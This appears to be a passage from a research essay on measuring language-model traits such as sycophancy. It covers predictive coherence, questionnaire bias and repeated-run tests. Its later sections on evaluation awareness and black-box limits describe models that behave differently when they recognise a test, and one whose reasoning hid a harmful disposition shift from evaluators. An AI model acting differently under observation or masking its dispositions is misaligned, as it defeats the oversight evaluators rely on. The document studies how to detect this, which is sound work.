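| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0%, 0.88 | 80.7%, 0.76 | 61.2%, 1.07 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77.0%, 0.79 | 80.5%, 1.28 | 62.2%, 1.27 |

Without seeds, the model settled on much worse answers than it gave to an ordinary question, with 50% accuracy on common sense instead of 78%. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding speeds up the process without changing, on average, the distribution the model settles on. A gain of 28 percentage points is hard to reconcile with that claim, so the seeds seem to have changed the distribution too.

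Less drift didn't always mean better forecasts. The fine-tuned model drifted less than the original with the same seeds, but its log loss was higher on two of the three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence does not guarantee calibration.

This task also differs from the evaluator's. The prompt told the model to make each answer independent of the previous ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would show no drift, but the share of each letter would be the same in every long list, so the lists would represent no epistemic uncertainty. An evaluator measuring sycophancy needs a predictor that learns from its simulated answers at the right speed. The study shows that drift can be brief and that training can reduce it, but not that a language model could replace the urn.

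### Nearly Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that exact tests set the wrong standard. A Bayesian's forecast doesn't depend on the order of exchangeable examples, whereas a language model's usually does. In their view, the important question is how much worse this makes the language model's forecasts. They measure this by code length, which is the log loss added up over a whole series. If the answers follow the Bayesian model, the language model's expected code length exceeds the Bayesian's by the sum of the KL divergences between their forecasts at each step.

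This extra loss is the loss that would remain if the evaluator averaged the model's forecasts over all orders of the examples, plus a penalty, never negative, for using a single arbitrary order. Suppose that after 6 agreements in 20, a predictor forecasts 0.22 for half of the possible orders and 0.42 for the rest. The average, 0.32, is almost exactly the urn's forecast. Using a single order adds 0.024 to the expected loss per answer, less than 4% of the urn's expected loss of 0.63. A forecast can therefore move by 20 percentage points because of an irrelevant change in order and still score nearly as well as the urn's Bayesian forecast.

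Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss for two Qwen2.5 models that had seen 256 coin tosses. Converted to natural logarithms, it was about 0.014 per toss for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for the 14-billion-parameter one. They mixed the models' forecasts with a 1% share of equal probabilities to prevent infinite losses.

Those losses are small compared with the 0.69 for a fair coin toss, but not compared with the loss from uncertainty about the coin's exact rate. After 256 tosses, that uncertainty adds only about 0.002 per toss to even a perfect Bayesian's loss. The smaller model's error was seven times as large. Averaging its forecasts over many orderings of the tosses reduced the error to about 0.0015 on a closely related measure. An evaluator who wants to detect epistemic uncertainty in a large sample would need that averaging, which requires a separate forecast for each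 ordering.

After 256 tosses, a Bayesian forecast is almost the same as the raw share of heads, so closely matching the Bayesian forecast is weak evidence of Bayesian behaviour. Small samples are more informative. After four draws from a set of four symbols, the smaller model's averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, because the model assigned some probability to symbols it had not yet seen.

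The argument supports using language models to forecast the next answer. If the evaluator needs only that forecast, a failed martingale test may matter little. But the argument does not justify predictive resampling. The predictor that was always one percentage point too high had almost no extra code length, but it gave a badly wrong distribution for the long-run rate. Code length is also computed on real answers, so it does not measure how the model behaves when it forecasts from its own output.

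Averaging a model's forecasts over different orders of its input improves them by amounts that vary widely between tasks and models. On 1,200 general-knowledge questions, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. On questions with unordered passages of evidence, the same kind of averaging lowered the log loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

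### Bets a forecaster is sure to lose

Another of de Finetti's tests of coherence is whether a Dutch book exists, meaning a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds on which the forecaster loses overall whatever happens. He proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this test to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

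The researchers gave the models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for probabilities for the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations, each in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for either, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone could buy bets on the two separate events, sell a bet on the combined one, and make a profit of 0.011 per unit staked whatever the stock did.

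The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a set of forecasts coherent requires changing at least one of them by at least the guaranteed profit, which averages about 20 percentage points for Mistral. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

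Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Some irrelevant remarks, such as a user's uninformed guess of 70%, increased the incoherence up to tenfold. Asking about linked events for two stocks added 0.0024 to the guaranteed profit, which was originally 0.0021. Asking each question five times and averaging the answers reduced the incoherence only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Asking about all 14 events in one conversation almost eliminated the incoherence.

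An evaluator could get inconsistent probabilities by asking a chat model separately for the chance that a target agrees on the next prompt, on both of the next two, and on at least five of the next twenty. Computing all three from one set of simulated series would be safer. A predictor that generates answers in order has a single joint distribution, the product of its successive forecasts, and no Dutch book is possible against probabilities computed from it.

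That joint distribution can still drift. It might give the 500th prompt a higher chance of agreement than the 21st, even though the evaluator regards the two as interchangeable. Dutch-book tests and martingale tests therefore detect different faults, and an evaluator who uses a predictor's stated probabilities as well as its simulations needs it to pass both.

### Changing the training or the network

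The simplest remedy is to train on shuffled histories, as Wang and colleagues did with their question–answer pairs. Falck and colleagues provide some direct evidence that suitable training reduces drift. They fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 on 10,000 series of coin tosses, each with a randomly chosen probability of heads. Afterwards, the model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the tests.

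A designer can also build order invariance into the network. The causal mask in an ordinary language model lets each item in the input draw only on earlier items. Some networks for exchangeable data instead let all the observed answers draw on one another, so their order can't affect the forecast. Mittal and colleagues proved that the forecast can still drift in such networks.

The order-invariant mask also requires more computation. Each new answer changes the calculations for all the others, so the work needed to simulate T answers grows with T³, compared with roughly T² for a causal mask, which lets the network store and reuse its earlier calculations. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the two designs performed about equally well on series no longer than those in training. On longer series, the causal mask was about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training.

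Another approach is to change the position information the network receives. Chlon and colleagues trained small networks on coin tosses and found that the forecasts were almost independent of order if the network had no information about each toss's position. In Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position count at each example. This reduced the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, while the log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a control task where it mattered which example came first, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66. The change is therefore safe only if the evaluator is sure that order is irrelevant.

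The evaluator still needs to simulate more than one step, since a single forecast doesn't distinguish the two coins. Mittal and colleagues show how much reward can be lost by using only one-step forecasts in a repeated choice between an uncertain option and one with a known reward. Thompson sampling, a standard method, chooses according to a random draw from the evaluator's uncertainty. The reward it loses normally grows with the square root of the number of choices, but can grow in proportion to that number if it uses only one-step forecasts.

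Longer simulations separate the two kinds of uncertainty better, but they also give drift more time to build up. As a compromise, the evaluator could stop early and correct for the missing variance. With the 22-ball urn, ten simulated answers produce 10/32 of the final variance in the share of "agree" balls, so the evaluator could multiply the variance by 3.2. This correction is exact for the urn, but it would be reasonable for a language model only if the model's forecasts respond to new answers much as an urn's do.

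### Separating the uncertainties without exact coherence

Some recent methods try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without long simulations. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) have the language model generate hypothetical answers to a few extra questions. They then measure how much these answers reduce the entropy of the answer of interest. For an exchangeable predictor, this reduction is a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty, so the method searches for the extra questions that make it as large as possible.

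The bound can be far too low when answers are noisy. In the running example, the epistemic part of the uncertainty about one answer is 0.022. One imagined answer reveals only 0.0009 of it, and twenty reveal about 0.010, less than half. An evaluator who took the bound as an estimate would think there was little left to learn from further testing.

Jayasekera and colleagues average the language model's forecasts over shuffled versions of the examples to bring it closer to exchangeability. They also reject any extra question if averaging over its imagined answers shifts the forecast by more than a set amount, which is a small martingale test for each question. They report that the estimates behaved much like a Bayesian model's and helped in choosing between options and detecting unfamiliar inputs. But the proof of the bound assumes exact exchangeability, so a real language model's epistemic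 uncertainty could be lower than the "lower bound".

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid simulation altogether. Their method uses the forecasts that the predictor made as the real answers came in. If pₖ is the forecast after k answers, the variance of the long-run rate after n answers is approximately

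(1/n²) Σ k²(pₖ − pₖ₋₁)².

The formula includes the factor k² because a forecast should move less as answers accumulate. Suppose the six agreements came on prompts 3, 6, 10, 13, 16 and 20. For the urn with a uniform prior, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.087, while the exact value is 0.097. The same answers in a different order would make the formula give a somewhat different result.

The formula holds under weaker conditions than the martingale property. Individual forecasts may drift, as long as the upward and downward drifts cancel and any remainder shrinks quickly enough. Fortini and colleagues found that small networks trained on coin tosses behaved consistently with these conditions.

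They then applied the method to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They could not check whether TabPFN met the conditions, and earlier studies had found that it lacks the martingale property. In 50 repetitions on each of three kinds of artificial data, 95% intervals for single predictions contained the truth 87% to 97% of the time with 200 observations and 98% to 100% with 1,000. Intervals designed to cover the truth at all the test points at once did much worse in the smaller samples, succeeding as little as 48% of the time. Neither result supports using the formula on 20 answers from a chatbot.

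The method also gave low epistemic uncertainty in regions far from any data, where TabPFN assigned the outcomes nearly equal probabilities. It counted nearly all the uncertainty there as aleatoric, even though observations from those regions could remove some of it. An evaluator who relied on the method might therefore not test the kinds of prompt that the chatbot had never received.

A different solution is to take only the first forecast from the network and update it with a formula that cannot drift. Fortini and colleagues compared their method with one of this kind by Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer, whose updating formula is based on the normal distribution. For normally distributed data, Nagler and Rügamer's intervals contained the truth at least 97% of the time, but they were about twice as wide. For count data, their 95% intervals contained the truth only 30% of the time with 200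 observations and 7% with 1,000. The updating formula was coherent but wrong for count data, so more observations narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

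## Is a hidden property fully captured by future answers?

A predictor with none of these faults would simulate futures that show how often the chatbot will agree with mistaken users in the long run, and how uncertain that figure is. On the predictive view, this is all there is to know about the chatbot's sycophancy, because θ is a function of the complete series of answers. Realists about traits hold instead that sycophancy is whatever inside the chatbot causes it to agree, such as a pattern in its weights, and that this cause can exist even if no answer ever reveals it.

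### Traits that never show

A glass that its owner packs in foam and never drops is still fragile, even though its history looks just like a steel cup's. Realists think a chatbot can also have a property that never shows in its behavior. Suppose a chatbot would give in to every aggressive user and to no polite one, but only polite people ever use it. Its long-run rate of giving in is zero, but it still differs from a chatbot that would correct anyone.

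Predictivists can reply that the series also includes the answers the chatbot would give to aggressive users, even if no such user ever appears. But de Finetti preferred answers to parameters because bets on answers can be settled, and there is no way to settle a bet on the answer to a prompt that nobody sends. The evaluator would also have to forecast behaviour in conditions for which there may be no data. Yet if only actual answers count, the trait depends on who happens to use the chatbot.

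The choice matters for decisions about AI. A company that will sell the chatbot only to polite users needs the rate among those users, while a regulator who expects the company to open it to everyone later needs to know how it would treat users who aren't polite.

Realists also argue that causes allow forecasts to carry over to new conditions. If one mechanism makes a chatbot give in about both politics and arithmetic, evidence about politics is also evidence about arithmetic. But behaviours grouped under one name may not share a mechanism. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preprint which argues, from a literature review and a survey of experts, that sycophancy consists of several distinct propensities. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If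 the preprint is right, there may be no single cause of sycophancy for a realist to find, but a predictor can forecast each kind of answer without knowing whether they share a cause.

### Predictable answers to personality questionnaires

A language model's answers to a human personality questionnaire can be easy to predict and still mislead an evaluator about a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares the answers of 56 language models to a 300-item questionnaire with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, for example, the questionnaire includes both forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things"), and reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less ("I keep my cool").

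Their measurement model says that a respondent's answer to an item is

m + k(t − m) + b + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, t is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. The last quantity, b, is response bias, a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item asks. The table gives the expected answers of two imaginary models on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3.

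| Model | Trait t | Bias b | Forward items | Reverse items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the questionnaire has only forward items, both models average 4. A predictor would forecast their next answers equally well, and a thousand more forward items would not separate them. The evaluator would conclude that model B is more neurotic than average, although its trait level is exactly at the midpoint. Scoring the forecasts on hidden answers can't expose this mistake, because the forecasts are correct and the mistake is treating the forecast answers as a measure of neuroticism.

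Adding a few reverse items doesn't solve the problem. A predictor could learn that model B answers 4 to everything and forecast both kinds of item perfectly. But if 80% of the items are forward-keyed, the usual scoring method, which flips the reverse answers, still gives model B a neuroticism score of 3.6. Only equal numbers of forward and reverse items, or an explicit correction for bias, give the right score of 3.

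Meyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by correlating each respondent's average answer on forward items with their average on reverse items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For the five personality traits, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among language models. Under the measurement model, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, where ρ is this correlation. That gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for language models.

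The bias also made the questionnaires look reliable. Among 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, the language models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61 on tests with few or no reverse items. Psychologists would normally take this as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, the correlation was nearly zero.

The 81% to 90% figure describes only differences between models. If developers train all their assistants towards the same calm, agreeable character, the assistants will differ little in the measured trait, and bias will account for most of the remaining differences even if each assistant has a definite character. The bias was also smaller in the ten proprietary models, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.48 in the open ones. It was 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, before the current leading models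 came out.

They leave open whether language models lack stable dispositions or whether the questionnaires are unsuitable, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" hardly applies to a chatbot. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the between-model variance in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. It was associated with how far a model attributed conscious experience to itself, a difference that psychologists probably did not have in mind when they wrote questionnaires for people.

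Realists are right that perfect forecasts of answers to the forward items did not reveal the trait, and predictivists are right that answers to the reverse items, which separated models A and B, are also observations. But someone had to suspect that trait and bias could vary separately before they would write the reverse items, and a low log loss on the forward items would not have given them a reason to suspect it.

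The sycophancy test should likewise include some prompts where agreeing with the mistaken user means answering "no", such as "Canberra isn't the capital of Australia, is it?" A chatbot that answers "yes" to 30% of questions, regardless of their content, would seem to agree with 30% of users on ordinary prompts and 70% on these.

### Repeated runs and reworded questions

Even when the answers measure the right thing, the evaluator has to decide which future answers are exchangeable with those already observed. The easiest case is another run of the same prompt in a fresh conversation with the same settings. The order of such runs doesn't matter, so earlier runs are a sound basis for forecasting the next one. It is less clear how far they support forecasts about other prompts.

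*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested both kinds of forecast on 18 recent models. The exam contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. From these runs, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer correctly on a single try, on all four tries at one question, and on all 16 tries at a family, four at each question.

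| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure. Some drop is inevitable, since one failure in 16 tries counts against the whole family. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, the figure would be about 61%. The actual figure is much higher because failures cluster on particular questions. The clearest example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which usually got a question right every time or wrong every time. It gave four correct answers to the same question 97.5% of the time, compared with the 91.5% expected from independent tries.

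A success rate pooled over all the questions therefore describes few individual questions, and an evaluator who can repeat a prompt should estimate a separate rate for it. Repetition doesn't remove all uncertainty, however. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model always failed, and the rest came from questions it failed only sometimes.

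Rewording gave a different result. A model that failed because it lacked a skill would tend to fail all four questions in the family, but Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of passing a whole family was 80.5%, compared with 77.4% if its successes on the questions were independent. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one.

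This counts against a simple realist account in which each failure reveals a missing ability. But the failures were not random, because different models often failed the same wording. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A predictor trained on other models' answers could predict that failure even if nobody could identify its cause.

The results also help estimate how much evidence a set of related prompts provides. The earlier set of 20 prompts in five scenarios provided only as much evidence as five independent prompts, because rewording never changed the answer. In the exam, the correlation between questions in the same family was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the best models. If answers about sycophancy were equally correlated, the 20 prompts would provide as much evidence as 12 to 16 independent ones.

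None of these error rates applies directly to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so the exam contains far more pitfalls than ordinary conversation does. The rates also depend on the model's settings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the strictest measure with the highest reasoning effort, but 74.3% with low effort.

### Forecasting behaviour from a single run

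Running every prompt many times takes a lot of compute, especially with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained networks to forecast the results of repeated runs from a single run. They take a position close to the predictive view, arguing that trust in an AI system depends on being able to forecast its behaviour, and that explanations are valued mainly because they make such forecasts possible.

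They chose two quantities to forecast:

- rerun consistency, the probability that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer;
- counterfactual sensitivity, the extent to which removing one part of the prompt would make that answer less likely.

The training data came from running the target model ten times on each prompt and ten more times on each version of the prompt with a part removed. If seven of the ten original runs gave the same answer, the consistency score for each of those seven was 6/9, the share of the other runs that matched. If an answer appeared in all ten original runs but in only four after a sentence was removed, the sensitivity score for that sentence was 0.6.

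The researchers made the forecaster by training a copy of the target model to estimate these scores from the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer. They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which estimated the scores from the same material. They also tried a simple internal signal for each quantity. The signal for consistency was the probability that the target gave to its final answer, and the signal for sensitivity was a measure of how strongly that answer drew on each part of the prompt.

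The table shows rank correlations between the forecasts and the true scores on problems in mathematics, logic and fact-checking, although the Qwen tests left out mathematics. A value of 1 means the forecasts were in exactly the right order, and 0 means their order had no relation to the right order.

| Target model and quantity | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Simple signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
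| OLMo-3-7B-Think, consistency | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, consistency | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth as much computing power as the two large models. Its biggest advantage was in forecasting consistency, where leaving out the written reasoning lowered the correlation for OLMo from 0.57 to 0.32. For sensitivity, leaving it out lowered the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.71, although Levy and colleagues describe the loss as substantial for both tasks.

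An urn model that records only "agree" or "not" discards this kind of information. If the reasoning shows whether the chatbot nearly gave the opposite answer, the evaluator can learn more from one run than from drawing one ball. But a rank correlation doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster that halved every probability would rank the prompts the same way and get the same correlation, so the evaluator would still have to check log loss before using its probabilities in a simulation.

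The forecaster did much worse on unfamiliar types of problems. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two of the three datasets and tested it on the third, the correlations for OLMo's consistency were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12. After some training on the third dataset, they rose to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. A single run is therefore informative only if the forecaster has already learned how similar runs turn out.

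### When the developer changes the model

Anyone who forecasts the answer to the 500th prompt assumes that the same chatbot will give it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that companies update their models without changing the names. He cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

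An evaluator can allow for updates, but doing so makes the uncertainty much wider. Suppose the evaluator knows that the current version's rate of agreement is exactly 0.30, and that the next update has a one-in-five chance of replacing it with a new rate, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The standard deviation for the rate after the update is then 0.15. That is more than the 0.10 that remained after only 20 answers from a chatbot that never changes, and further tests of the old version can't reduce this uncertainty.

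Truong and colleagues argue that a single estimate for a changing system is out of date by the time anyone reports it, and that evaluators should estimate how the trait changes over time. To do so, evaluators have to distinguish real changes from chance variation. Kaplan's method begins with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how large a later change must be for the evaluator to detect it.

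### Tests and real conversations

An unchanged model may still behave differently outside tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that test results can overstate or understate how well a model behaves elsewhere. A model that detects a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activations. A model can represent this difference without it affecting its answers, so the finding does not prove that test answers are misleading. But it does give evaluators a reason to treat tests and real conversations as separate groups, as with aggressive and mild prompts, until evidence shows that the answers match.

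One indirect check for evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real traffic, except in a test of attempts to get around safeguards. The report adds that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

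Evaluators can also make the tests more like real use. According to AI Evaluation Digest, OpenAI has shown that evaluators can often replace specially built test environments with records of past conversations and have the tested model generate the next turn. Records drawn at random are a fair sample of past use, but people may change how they write to the chatbot once its behavior changes.

### Conditions that tests rarely contain

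Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved a limit on black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only a system's outputs. If the system's behaviour depends on conditions that are rare in testing but common in use, no analysis of the test answers can reliably estimate the risk in use unless the test is large enough that those conditions are likely to appear.

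Suppose a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 test prompts but in a tenth of real conversations. A random sample of 1,000 test prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. Two chatbots that differ only under this condition would usually produce the same test results, even if one agreed with mistaken users 10 percentage points more often in real use.

All three schools face this limit. An interval from random sampling covers only the bank of prompts the sample was drawn from. A prior or a learned predictor gives a probability for the unseen behaviour, but that probability comes almost entirely from assumptions made before the test, as in the case of no bad answers in 20.

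The theorem is a worst-case result. Under it, good test answers alone can't rule out that a chatbot is hiding something. Srivastava notes that the theorem does not imply that ordinary training produces the kind of model it describes, so it is no evidence that any particular chatbot is hiding something. Srivastava recommends combining tests with monitoring during use, safeguards in training and measurements of the model's internal workings.

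### Widening the set of predicted observations

Predictivists can accept all of these cases and conclude that the evaluator was predicting too few kinds of observation. Answers to reverse-keyed items and reworded questions, behaviour in real conversations and readings from inside the network are all observations. On this view, a trait is what a wide enough set of them would reveal, and the realist's hidden cause is just a set of observations the evaluator has not yet made.

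Kaplan's main experiment is a good test of this reply. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. He then asked each model about matters such as whether it would accept being stopped, and used published code to measure how its internal activations moved along directions associated with particular traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, these measurements and the answers shifted together as the share of harmful advice increased.

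In Qwen3.5-9B, which does reason before answering, the internal readings shifted in the same way but the answers did not. Even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. They changed clearly only at 90%. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers of the same fine-tuned models shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice, closely matching the internal readings.

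The natural explanation for realists, which Kaplan also gives, is that the disposition had changed all along and reasoning kept the change from showing in the answers. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text also appeared to hide some of the change, roughly half as much as real reasoning did, although this estimate is less certain. This result complicates the idea that the model's reasoning led it to behave better.

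Predictivists can describe the same facts without positing a hidden disposition. The model answers one way with reasoning on and another way with it off, and the internal readings help to forecast the answers given with it off. This description is accurate, but it would have been hard to reach by prediction alone. Suppose an evaluator had trained a predictor on Qwen models with up to 75% harmful advice, using only answers given with reasoning on. The internal readings would have been useless for forecasting those answers, so the predictor would have learned to give them no weight. They became useful only because Kaplan thought of switching the reasoning off.

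Choosing which observations to predict therefore settles much of what realists settle with a theory of the trait. An evaluator who widens the set of observations also has to decide how much weight to give each condition, as with aggressive and gentle users. If a chatbot gives in to 5% of mistaken users with reasoning on and 40% with it off, its overall rate is 8.5% when a tenth of users switch reasoning off and 22.5% when half do.

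Internal measurements can also help when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Kaplan cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could make it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations. Srivastava likewise shows theoretically that internal measurement can overcome the limit on black-box tests, provided that the measurement detects the relevant condition better than chance and the evaluator has samples from real use.

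The two views nearly agree if the set of observations is wide enough. A predictivist who counts every answer the chatbot could give in any condition, along with every internal reading, has included almost everything a realist would call evidence of the trait. But most evaluators can't observe nearly that much. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a company's chatbot can't see its activations and may not be able to switch off its reasoning, so the wider definition includes observations that only the developer can make.
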